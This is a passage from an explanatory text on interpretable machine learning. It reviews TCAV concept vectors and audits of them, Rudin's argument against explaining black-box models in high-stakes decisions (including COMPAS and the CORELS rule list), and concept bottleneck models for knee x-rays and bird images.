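Other results pointed to biases. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the class "ping-pong ball" was sensitive to a particular race, which agreed with an earlier study of the same bias. Neither network had been given labels for gender or race. For "dumbbell", arms were more important than the other concepts tested, probably because many of the training pictures show someone lifting one. Thirty pictures per concept from an image search were enough for this test.

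These findings are plausible, but nobody knew the right answers in advance. To check the vectors themselves, Kim and colleagues used them to sort other images. The striped images closest to the vector for "CEO" showed pinstripes. This suggests that the vector had captured something about business clothes, which is reasonable for pictures of CEOs but not quite the same as the concept of a CEO.

### Captioned cabs and cucumbers

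To test TCAV against an approximate ground truth, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption written on the image. In one training set, the caption always matched the picture. In the others, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct caption with a fixed probability, up to 100 per cent. A network could therefore learn to use the caption, the object or both.

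To find out whether each network had learned to use the image or the caption, they tested it on pictures without captions. High accuracy meant that it had used the image. They then computed one concept vector from pictures of the class and another from captioned pictures in which every pixel outside the caption was shuffled.

All four networks recognised cabs without captions, and TCAV gave the image a high score in each case. For cucumbers, networks trained on less reliable captions had higher accuracy without captions and higher TCAV scores for the image.

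The ground truth is only approximate because a network that can recognise a cab without a caption may still rely on the caption when there is one. The test also covered just three classes and four networks, but it shows that the scores can follow a known change in what a network has learned.

Kim and colleagues then showed saliency maps for two of the networks to 50 workers on Mechanical Turk, who rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. The workers answered correctly 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one of the two kinds of map led to the right conclusion, the other did not.

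This is good evidence that the maps did not make the difference clear. But the workers saw no TCAV scores, so the study did not test whether people would understand those better.

### Grading eye disease

The medical example was a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the back of the eye. Grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4. Doctors grade the disease by looking for signs such as tiny aneurysms or scars from laser treatment.

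For grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs doctors use and a low score to an irrelevant one. For grade 1, it also gave a high score to a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2. This matched a known error, since the network often graded mild cases as grade 2.

The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight for grade 1. TCAV had helped her find a likely cause of the error but gave her no way to correct it. Been Kim later co-wrote the 2020 paper on concept bottleneck models, which let users at least correct the value of a concept.

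### Different examples, different vectors

The user defines a concept with examples, so different examples may define a different concept. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested this on one scene classifier with two labelled image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. For each of 32 concepts, they trained one vector on each collection. The vectors separated images with the concept from images without it reasonably well, but the cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept averaged less than 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

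Two accurate classifiers can disagree like this if, for example, a layer has two activations that are both 1 for every striped image and both 0 for every other image. One classifier may use only the first activation, so that $v = (1, 0)$, and another only the second, so that $v = (0, 1)$. Both classify every image correctly. If the gradient of the zebra score is $(1, -1)$ for every zebra image, the first vector gives $S = 1$ and a TCAV score of 1, while the second gives $S = -1$ and a TCAV score of 0. High accuracy therefore does not show that $v$ is the direction the network uses.

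Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the image collections caused the vectors to differ. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal images but only 0.5 per cent of those in ADE20k. Network Dissection has the same problem. When they used it to name 123 of the classifier's units, 60 got very different names depending on the collection. One unit was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. They recommend choosing example images that resemble the network's training data.

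They also questioned whether the concepts in an explanation are simpler than the class it explains. Explaining "bathroom" with "toilet" and "shower" makes sense if the network recognises these objects first and infers the room from them. To test this, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict concepts from a pretrained network's features. They measured average precision, adjusted for how common each label is:

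| | Median for concepts | Median for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts, scene classes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| Caltech bird attributes, bird species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

In one explanation of "bathroom" from a method other than TCAV, all five main concepts were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself, so they may have been correlated with the room without being the evidence for it.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the concepts. The scene network had been trained on the scene classes, whereas the concept classifiers used features learned for other labels. Noisy attribute labels may also have lowered the figure for the birds. But TCAV also depends on a linear classifier, and if that classifier can hardly detect a concept, the vector derived from it means little.

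In a study with 125 participants, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how many concepts people can handle. Participants found 71.7 per cent of the concepts present in an image when they had 8 to check, but only 56.8 per cent when they had 32. Those given explanations based on 8 concepts correctly guessed which of four classes the model had chosen 64.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.0 per cent for those who saw only example images of each class, a small difference given how much individual results varied. The explanations were weighted lists of concepts, so the results apply more to bottleneck models than to TCAV, which can test one concept at a time.

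### Red triangles and contradictory layers

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, made synthetic images of coloured and textured shapes to control which concepts occur together. One class was "striped triangles". When every combination of colour and shape was equally common, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers. When triangles were the only red shapes in the training data, "red" also had a high score, although colour was not part of the class definition.

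Nicolson and colleagues consider the score for red misleading. The second network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so it probably did not need the colour. This argument isn't conclusive, because everything red in this dataset was a triangle, and the network could have used red as extra evidence without depending on it. TCAV cannot settle the question, since the vectors for "red" and "triangle" partly overlap and a high score for one may come from the other.

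A concept's measured influence can also depend on the layer chosen. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although the linear classifiers could detect shapes with over 93 per cent accuracy in both. In a network trained on ImageNet, 2.1 per cent of the scores measured showed complete disagreement between layers, and 14 per cent showed considerable disagreement.

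The random images also caused a problem in a melanoma classifier. Concept classifiers for medical signs were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate when trained against random images, and guessing would give 50. Training them against images that experts had marked as lacking the sign raised accuracy to 60 to 75 per cent. Rulers and dark corners, which have nothing to do with the disease, were easier to detect, with 80 to 90 per cent accuracy.

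### Repairs to the vector and the score

Nicolson and colleagues recommend that people who use concept vectors test several layers and compare the vectors of related concepts. For instance, the vectors for "regular streaks" and "irregular streaks" should not be similar. They also recommend checking whether a vector depends on where the concept appears in the image, because a vector trained on stripes at the left edge may not represent stripes elsewhere.

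Other researchers changed how the vector is computed. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) describes one alternative, PatternCAV, which subtracts the average activations of the other images from those of the concept images. In the example with two identical activations, this gives a vector in the direction $(1, 1)$. With the gradient $(1, -1)$, $S$ is then 0, instead of 1 or −1 depending on the classifier. However, if most of the striped examples were photographed outdoors, the vector still includes the outdoor background.

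TCAV results can change from one run to the next because the concept activation vector depends on which random images the user draws. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) studied this problem in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* and derived rules for how many random images are needed.

More images make the vector more stable, but Schnoor and colleagues point out that the score may not become more stable with it. If a concept has no effect, $S$ fluctuates around zero. More data make the fluctuations smaller, but the sign remains a coin toss, and TCAV counts only the sign. They therefore replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth one:

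$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\big(\alpha\, S(x_i)\big),$$

where $m$ is the number of images and $\Phi$ rises gradually from 0 to 1, with a value of 0.5 at zero. (It is the cumulative normal distribution.) With $\alpha = 1$, the four zebra photographs from the earlier example count as 0.66, 0.16, 0.76 and 0.73, so the score is 0.57 instead of 0.75. A very large $\alpha$ gives the original TCAV score.

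Schnoor and colleagues recommend setting $\alpha$ for each image to 1 divided by the standard error of $S$. Each term then estimates the probability that the concept's effect is positive. If $S$ is 0.4 with a standard error of 0.4, the term is 0.84. If the standard error is 0.1 instead, the term is almost 1.

This setting reduces the instability but doesn't remove it. Under their statistical model, the term for a concept with no effect is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is a third of that of a coin toss scored 0 or 1. The term also doesn't measure importance, because a tiny effect that is certain to be positive still counts as nearly 1.

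Some successors changed more of TCAV. Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE) finds candidate concepts in image segments, so the user doesn't have to choose them. Concept activation regions represent a concept as a region of activation space instead of a single direction. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) counts them among the nonlinear methods. Bjøru and colleagues use a causal model of the concepts to estimate how likely it is that changing one concept would change the prediction.

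### Audits with known answers

Recent audits have tested concept explanations when the right answer is at least partly known. Much of this work concerns medical images. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) audited two other systems that produce concept explanations for retinal photographs and found that reliability varied with the concept and the system.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without one artefact, the outline of a microscope lens. They then audited it with nine sets of images in which the artefact accompanied melanoma increasingly often. As this correlation rose, a linear probe assigned more importance to the lens, up to 12 per cent of the total for all concepts. Two methods based on concept vectors also gave it high scores. In a similar test with an artificial timestamp, the timestamp's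 share of importance under standard concept vectors varied between 0.5 and 11 per cent from one set to the next.

A network can react to an artefact it has never encountered, so a score above zero is not necessarily wrong. But the network did not change during the audit, so its apparent reliance on the lens should not have grown with the correlation in the test images. Rane and colleagues' own method, ICON, measures how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the class. It assigned less than 1 per cent to both artefacts in the last two layers. The researchers designed the comparison to demonstrate ICON, so an independent test would be more convincing.

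Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested TCAV itself in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. They trained 16 classifiers, each to detect one known sign, such as a pigment network, in pairs of skin images matched on six other signs. A reliable method should rank that sign first. Their implementation of TCAV ranked it first for 11 of the 16 classifiers, but for none of the four that used a vision transformer, a newer type of network. They also tried the version in the software library Captum, with its default settings, on three classifiers, and it did not rank the right sign first for any of them. Because 95.8 per cent of its scores were exactly 0 or 1, it was hard to rank one concept above another.

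Rahman and colleagues' own method generates images in which one sign gradually becomes stronger and measures how the classifier's output changes. It found the right sign for all 16 classifiers. However, it had failed an earlier test they set for it, and strengthening one sign often changed others too, so it is not a perfect standard either.

They also tried the methods on a classifier trained with shuffled melanoma labels. Its output hardly varied between images, but its largest TCAV effect was 83 per cent of the typical value for real melanoma classifiers. Since TCAV counts only the direction of each effect, a classifier that barely responds to a concept can have as extreme a score as one that depends on it. For the image-editing method, the equivalent figure was 2 per cent, or 47 per cent after adjusting for how much each classifier's output normally varies.

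TCAV's results also changed when Rahman and colleagues retrained a classifier with the same architecture from a different random start. The concept rankings before and after retraining had an average correlation of 0.32. This change may reflect real differences in what the classifiers learned, but their results under the image-editing method were much more alike, with a correlation of 0.88.

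## The case for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions

Audits of TCAV found that its results can change with the example images, the layer and the random start of training. This uncertainty matters far more when a judge uses a model to decide on bail than when someone wonders why a program called a bird a jay. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can understand, rather than rely on explanations of black box models.

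Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if a company keeps it secret. Her main example is COMPAS, commercial software that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime.

### The argument step by step

1. An explanation of a black box is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the two always agreed, the user could keep the simple model and throw the black box away.
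2. If they do not always agree, the explanation is sometimes wrong. With 90 per cent agreement, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user doesn't know which.
3. On structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as age or debt, simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones.
4. People who make high-stakes decisions should therefore demand the simple model.

Rudin adds that an explanation can match a model's predictions and still give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data. A second model, meant to explain the first, could imitate it fairly well with a rule based on race. A defendant would then hear that the prediction depended on race when it did not. Rudin would call such imitations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

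The first two steps apply only to explanations meant to reproduce a model's output. A TCAV score has a narrower purpose, so it could be correct without making the network redundant. Rudin objects that partial explanations may leave out too much. In one of her examples, the saliency map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog, so neither map shows why the network prefers one label.

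The conclusion depends on the third step, which is an empirical claim. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more by reading the models to find and correct mistakes in the data. In a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead entered an interpretable model, which performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize. Both examples come from her own projects, so they show that the third step can hold but not how often it does.

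Rudin also proposes two possible rules for governments. The stricter one would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would make sellers of black boxes report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

### The dispute over COMPAS

In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, written for the news organisation ProPublica, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) compared the COMPAS scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. According to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*, 61 per cent of the people whom COMPAS rated likely to reoffend were arrested again. The overall error rate was roughly the same for black and white defendants, but COMPAS wrongly labelled black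 defendants as likely reoffenders twice as often as white defendants, and more often mislabelled white defendants as low risk.

ProPublica illustrated this with two people arrested for petty theft. A woman who had taken a child's bike and scooter, and had only juvenile misdemeanours on her record, scored 8 out of 10 for risk of reoffending. A man who had previously committed two armed robberies scored 3. He later committed another theft, while she did not reoffend.

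Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disputed the analysis. The Washington Post (2016) traced the disagreement to the question of what makes an algorithm fair. One definition requires a score to mean the same risk in every group, and another requires equal error rates. The following invented example satisfies the first definition and violates the second:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 50 people, 30 rearrested | 20 people, 12 rearrested |
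| Rated low risk | 50 people, 10 rearrested | 80 people, 16 rearrested |
| Wrongly rated high, among those not rearrested | 20 of 60 (33%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |
| Wrongly rated low, among those rearrested | 10 of 40 (25%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |

In both groups, "high risk" means a 60 per cent chance of rearrest and "low risk" a 20 per cent chance. The error rates still differ because a larger share of group A is rearrested. When groups have different rearrest rates, an imperfect score generally cannot give each label the same chance of rearrest in both groups and also have equal error rates.

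ProPublica also fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, with race as one of its inputs, and concluded that the scores depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin argues that this mistakes an approximation of COMPAS for an explanation of how it works. COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so the linear model may have used race to compensate for its poor fit. Her objection doesn't affect ProPublica's finding about error rates, which came from comparing predictions with outcomes.

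### Three rules in place of 130 answers

COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, tested whether a model short enough to memorise could do as well. Their algorithm, CORELS, learns a list of if-then rules, and the first rule that fits a person decides the prediction. In seven of ten runs on the Broward County data, it found this list or a very similar one:

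1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Although the list looks like a rule of thumb, CORELS can prove that no other list built from the same conditions has a lower value of

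$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.005$, an extra rule must correct at least 0.5 per cent of the training cases, or about 31 people, to be worth including. CORELS builds lists one rule at a time, and because later rules cannot undo the mistakes of earlier ones, it can avoid checking every possible list. If the first two rules already misclassify 35 per cent of the people, every longer list that begins with them will have a penalized error of at least 0.35 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.36. Once CORELS has found a complete list with a penalized error of 0.34, it can discard all of these lists at once. On the Broward data, the proof of optimality took about a minute. When Angelino and colleagues removed one of the algorithm's shortcuts, the search had not finished after two hours.

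ProPublica had published records for 7,214 people, and Angelino and colleagues used the 6,907 with no missing data. They trained on nine tenths of the records and tested on the rest, doing this ten times with a different tenth held out each time. They counted a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a prediction of arrest.

| | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across the ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| CORELS | 66.5% | 1.8 points |
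| COMPAS | 66.0% | 1.9 points |

Both methods are wrong about one defendant in three, and the difference between them is about 35 of the 6,907 people, well within the variation between tests.

The comparison slightly favors CORELS, which learned from Broward County records, whereas experts designed COMPAS from surveys for wider use. It is also stronger evidence against secrecy than against complexity because, as Rudin notes, COMPAS would probably count as interpretable if the company published it. A more relevant test of complexity compared CORELS with eight other learning algorithms, including random forests, and none was significantly more accurate on the same data. However, they all used just 13 yes-or-no features, so a complex model might still be able to make use of richer records.

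A judge who reads the list can see that it leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS leaves this out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know that. A 19-year-old man with a clean record can see that only his age and sex count against him, and object. The list also needs fewer entries, which makes typing errors less likely. If each entry has a 1 per cent chance of being mistyped, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three entries.

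The CORELS rule list had higher false-alarm rates for black defendants than for white defendants, much as COMPAS did, even though CORELS did not use race as a condition when Angelino and colleagues made it available. They point to the inputs as a likely cause, since the black defendants in the data were younger and had on average 4.4 recorded crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. A readable model makes the use of criminal history easier to discuss, but people still have to decide whether that use is fair.

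### Why a simple model might exist

Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect accurate simple models in many fields. The statistician Leo Breiman observed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well, and named this after *Rashomon*, a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines the Rashomon set as all models whose training loss is below a chosen threshold. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the collection of models under consideration, $L$ the loss and $f^*$ the best model, the set can be written as

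$$R(\epsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon\}.$$

The Rashomon ratio is the share of $\mathcal{F}$ that belongs to this set. Suppose $\mathcal{F}$ contains a million models, of which 1,000 are simple enough to read. If the ratio is 1 per cent and simple models are as likely to be accurate as the rest, about ten simple models should be in the set. If only one model in the million is accurate enough, the chance that it is simple is 1 in 1,000.

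The example assumes that simple models are as likely to be good as complex ones. If an outcome depends on a complicated interaction of twenty variables, a thousand complex models may perform equally well while every short rule list fails. Rudin's own version assumes that the good models make varied predictions and that simple functions can approximate some of those models. Even then, the argument only makes it likely that a good simple model exists. Finding one can be computationally very hard, which is why CORELS needs its shortcuts.

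*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) supports the argument with mathematical bounds and experiments. When the Rashomon set was large, most learning methods performed about equally well, and accurate simple models existed. A practitioner can therefore run several standard methods first, and if their accuracy is similar, it is probably worth searching for an interpretable model. Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee that one exists, though, because the methods may all have missed the same pattern.

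Later work examines why the Rashomon ratio is often large. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) show that noisier data lead to larger ratios, given the way analysts usually train models. Criminal-risk scoring involves this kind of noise, since two people with identical records may behave differently and no model of those records can separate them. The result is less encouraging for simple models in image recognition. A clear photograph of a zebra leaves little doubt about the right label, so a complex model has more to gain from finer detail.

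When a Rashomon set is large, models that are about equally accurate can also make different predictions for the same person. In the other three runs, CORELS found a list with one more rule, which predicts an arrest for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. A 23-year-old with two prior offences is therefore predicted to reoffend under one list but not the other, although the same method produced both lists from nearly the same data. Rudin regards having several models to choose from as an advantage, because experts can choose the one that makes the most sense to them. But that choice may decide the outcome for the 23-year-old, and a court would need a reason for it other than accuracy.

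### What "interpretable" means

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complains that researchers call models interpretable without saying what they mean. He distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, and *decomposable* if each input and parameter has an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* means that people understand the training procedure, for example that it always reaches the same solution.

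The CORELS list meets all three standards, but many supposedly interpretable models do not. A linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, and a long rule list may be harder to follow than a small neural network. Individual weights can also mislead. Lipton points out that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model includes age and immune deficiency. Old people are more likely to be vaccinated and more vulnerable to flu, so vaccination may look harmful if the model leaves out age.

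Rudin agrees that no single definition fits every field. For her, an interpretable model has a restricted form that makes it useful to someone or respects what experts know about the domain. Letting the definition vary is reasonable for research, but it makes it difficult to enforce her stricter proposal, a ban on black boxes wherever an interpretable model does as well. A regulator would first have to define "interpretable" separately for bail, loans and x-rays.

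### Existing models and raw data

Many organisations already own a model that works, and Kim and colleagues designed TCAV partly for them. Lipton also notes that post-hoc methods have the advantage of not reducing a model's accuracy. Rudin replies that in high-stakes decisions, avoiding a flawed model is worth the extra work by analysts, and that an organisation that explains a black box with a second model must check both for faults. Her reply is convincing for a court that can choose its software, but it does not help defendants or journalists, who can only study the model the court has chosen.

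The evidence is also weaker outside structured data. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) write that models designed to be easier to understand sometimes predict less accurately. Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters more for images and speech, where deep networks perform much better than older methods. Her case for interpretable image models rests on a few early systems, and she offers no comparable example for text.

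### Readers who miss the model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the common assumption that people who can see how a model works will notice when it goes wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants saw a linear model with its weights, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments, with practically the same predictions.

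The participants who saw the two-feature model's weights were best at guessing what it would predict. However, on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than participants with the eight-feature black box did, although following them would have improved their estimates.

The study also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was far too high. Participants who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than those who could not. The result held in the first two experiments but not in the third, in which participants wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model.

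Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People who saw the weights again did worse than those who didn't, but the difference was not significant among participants who got the warning.

These results suggest that a readable model doesn't automatically make its users better at supervising it, though they come from laypeople and a single task, so judges or doctors might do better. Transparency did help Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who knew which apartments the model would get wrong because they had read its weights. A person who studies a model in advance may find faults that someone handling one case after another would miss, so it may be best to give auditors the full model and its daily users a warning about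 unusual cases.

Rudin's medical example probably needs the same qualification. John Zech and colleagues found that their x-ray network was responding to the word "portable" on the images, which indicated the type of machine. Rudin is sure that an interpretable model would have exposed this. It might well have shown the developers the problem, but a busy radiologist could still have overlooked it.

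### From columns to pixels

The CORELS list is readable because people already understand terms like "age" and "prior offences". A list of three rules about the brightness of individual pixels would be just as short, but nobody could use it to understand a diagnosis. For images, Rudin therefore starts from how experts explain a picture to each other, which is usually by pointing to its parts.

Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues, including Rudin, built a network that works in a similar way. During training, it selects small parts of the training images as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. For a new photograph $x$, it measures the similarity $s_j(x)$ between some part of the photograph and each prototype $j$, and computes the score for class $c$ as a weighted sum:

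$$\text{score}_c(x) = \sum_j w_{cj}\, s_j(x).$$

If the head has a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 2, it adds 1.8 to the sparrow's score. The network computes its answer from these numbers, so they are not a post-hoc explanation. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ones they were built from. But the prototypes have no names and, like the similes for faces, don't show which property makes two things look alike.

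For a radiologist to be able to check an image model the way a judge can check the rule list, the model would need an intermediate layer of named values, such as "bone spur" or "narrow joint space", and a final step that is simple enough to follow and uses only those values. Each value would also have to measure the concept it is named after.

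## Concept bottleneck models

In 2020 Koh and colleagues built image models with such a layer and called them concept bottleneck models. They presented the design as a return to an old idea, describing the animal classifiers of Lampert and colleagues and the face classifiers of Kumar and colleagues as early versions that end-to-end networks had overtaken in accuracy. Koh and colleagues added a simple way to turn a modern network into a concept bottleneck model. They also studied what happens to the model's answer when someone corrects the concepts, which earlier researchers had left open.

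### A readable stage in the middle of a deep network

Other groups had recently put concept layers into deep networks for particular tasks. Koh and colleagues cite systems for retrieving images, answering questions about pictures and diagnosing eye disease.

De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, describe a system for three-dimensional retinal scans that DeepMind developed with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. One network assigns each point of the scan to one of 15 classes, which cover healthy tissue, signs of disease and image artefacts. A second network receives only this map and recommends how urgently to treat the patient. On 997 test patients, 5.5 per cent of the recommendations were wrong, compared with 6.7 and 6.8 per cent for the best two of eight experts working from the same scans. An end-to-end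 network also had an error rate of 5.5 per cent, so using the readable map did not reduce accuracy. The map also made it easier to move the system to another manufacturer's scanner, because only the first network needed retraining. However, the map lets through far more information than a bottleneck of ten or a hundred values.

### Independent, sequential and joint training

In a concept bottleneck model, $f(g(x))$, $g$ predicts $k$ concepts from the input $x$, and $f$ predicts the label from those concepts. Koh and colleagues build one by resizing a layer of an ordinary network to $k$ units, one per concept, and adding a loss that trains each unit to predict its concept. Every training example must include an input $x_i$, its true concept values $c_i$ and its label $y_i$, but the trained model can be used on new inputs without concept labels.

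Let $L_C$ measure the error in the concepts and $L_Y$ the error in the label. Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two parts:

1. An *independent* bottleneck learns each part from the true concept values, without reference to the other part:

$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_i L_C(g(x_i), c_i), \qquad \hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y(f(c_i), y_i).$$

2. A *sequential* bottleneck learns $\hat{g}$ in the same way, then trains $f$ on the predicted concepts, $\hat{c}_i = \hat{g}(x_i)$. It picks the $f$ with the lowest value of

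$$\sum_i L_Y(f(\hat{c}_i), y_i).$$

3. A *joint* bottleneck learns both parts at once:

$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \big[L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i) + \lambda L_C(g(x_i), c_i)\big].$$

Suppose $g$ returns 0.6 when there is a bone spur and 0.1 when there is none. The independent $f$ has learned only from zeros and ones, so it may treat 0.6 as a doubtful case, while the sequential $f$ has learned that 0.6 means a bone spur. Joint training can also change $g$ itself, in whatever way makes the label easier to predict. The number $\lambda$ sets how much concept errors count in joint training. As it approaches zero, the joint model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network, and as it grows very large, the joint model approaches the sequential one.

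### Accuracy on knees and birds

The medical test used 36,369 knee x-rays from 4,172 patients in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running study of people with or at risk of arthritis. The models predicted the severity of arthritis on a standard scale, here from 0 to 3. The ten concepts described bone spurs, hardened bone and narrow joint spaces in different parts of the knee, and radiologists had assessed them for individual x-rays. The other test used the Caltech birds, with the same values of the 112 attributes for every bird of a species.

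| Model | Knees, root mean square error | Birds, wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| End-to-end | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| End-to-end, concepts as a second output | 0.425 | 16.2% |

This experiment compares much the same network on the same images, with and without a concept layer. That controlled comparison was missing when DeepFace overtook the face attributes. On the knee images, the concept layer did not increase the error. On the bird images, the joint bottleneck's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the end-to-end model's. The model in the last row of the table learned from the same concept labels without a bottleneck and beat the joint bottleneck by 3.7 points, which suggests that the bottleneck reduced accuracy by more than the first comparison shows.

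The knees were a favourable case because radiologists use these same concepts to decide the grade. The study's record-keeping probably helped too. The study assessed most of the concepts only in people who had shown clear arthritis in at least one knee at some visit, and the researchers entered zeros for everyone else. A nonzero value therefore reflects the patient's history as well as the x-ray.

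With about a quarter of the knee data, the sequential bottleneck did as well as the end-to-end model did with all of it. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from linear regression. Assume that each concept is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise of variance $\sigma_C^2$, and that the label is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise of variance $\sigma_Y^2$. A model's excess error is its mean squared error minus that of the best possible predictor. If $r = \sigma_C^2 / \sigma_Y^2$ is the ratio of concept noise to label noise, then with many training examples,

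$$\frac{\text{excess error of the independent bottleneck}}{\text{excess error of the end-to-end model}} \le \frac{k/d + r}{1 + r}.$$

The end-to-end model estimates $d$ weights from labels that contain both kinds of noise. The bottleneck also estimates weights for all $d$ inputs, but from the concepts, which contain only the concept noise. It then estimates just $k$ more weights to predict the noisy label from the concepts. With 1,000 inputs and 10 concepts, $k/d$ is 0.01. If the label noise has variance 1 and the concept noise 0.1, then $r$ is 0.1 and the bound is (0.01 + 0.1) / 1.1 = 0.1, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the end-to-end model's excess error. If the concepts are as noisy as the label, the bound rises to about 0.5.

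The calculation assumes that the concepts capture everything in the input that is relevant to the label. It also assumes that each of the bottleneck model's two parts has its own training set, as large as the end-to-end model's only set. If the list of concepts is incomplete, the end-to-end model could easily do better.

Koh and colleagues also checked whether a post-hoc method could find the concepts in the end-to-end networks. They trained linear probes on several layers of the knee network. The best probes had an average concept error of 0.68, against 0.53 for the bottlenecks. On the birds, probes got 9 per cent of the attributes wrong and the bottlenecks 3 per cent. These results are a good reason to train on the concepts if a user knows in advance which ones matter. They are weaker evidence about what the end-to-end networks had learned, because a linear probe can miss information that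 a more flexible classifier would find.

### Correcting the concepts

Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist correcting the model by replacing its predicted concepts with the values in the dataset. They replaced the concepts in a fixed order, starting with the one whose correction had helped most on held-out x-rays. Correcting two concepts cut the error in the knee grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

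The training method affected how well corrections worked. With all ten concepts corrected, the independent bottleneck was the most accurate, although without corrections it had been slightly less accurate than the others. Its $f$ was trained on true concept values, which are what a user enters. In the bone spur example, the sequential $f$ was trained on predictions such as 0.6 and may never have received a 1.

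Koh and colleagues trained one joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$, which gave the concepts very little weight, and its error rose slightly when they replaced its concept values with the true ones. Knee models with a linear $f$ predicted concepts and grades about as well as those with a small neural network in its place, but benefited less from corrections. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference.

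Correcting the bird models was more awkward. In the sequential and joint versions, $f$ receives a raw score for each attribute, which can be any number, instead of a probability, so a user may know that the wing is red but not what score to enter. Koh and colleagues therefore entered the 95th percentile of each attribute's training scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no". When they connected $f$ to probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the joint model's error before any correction rose from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent.

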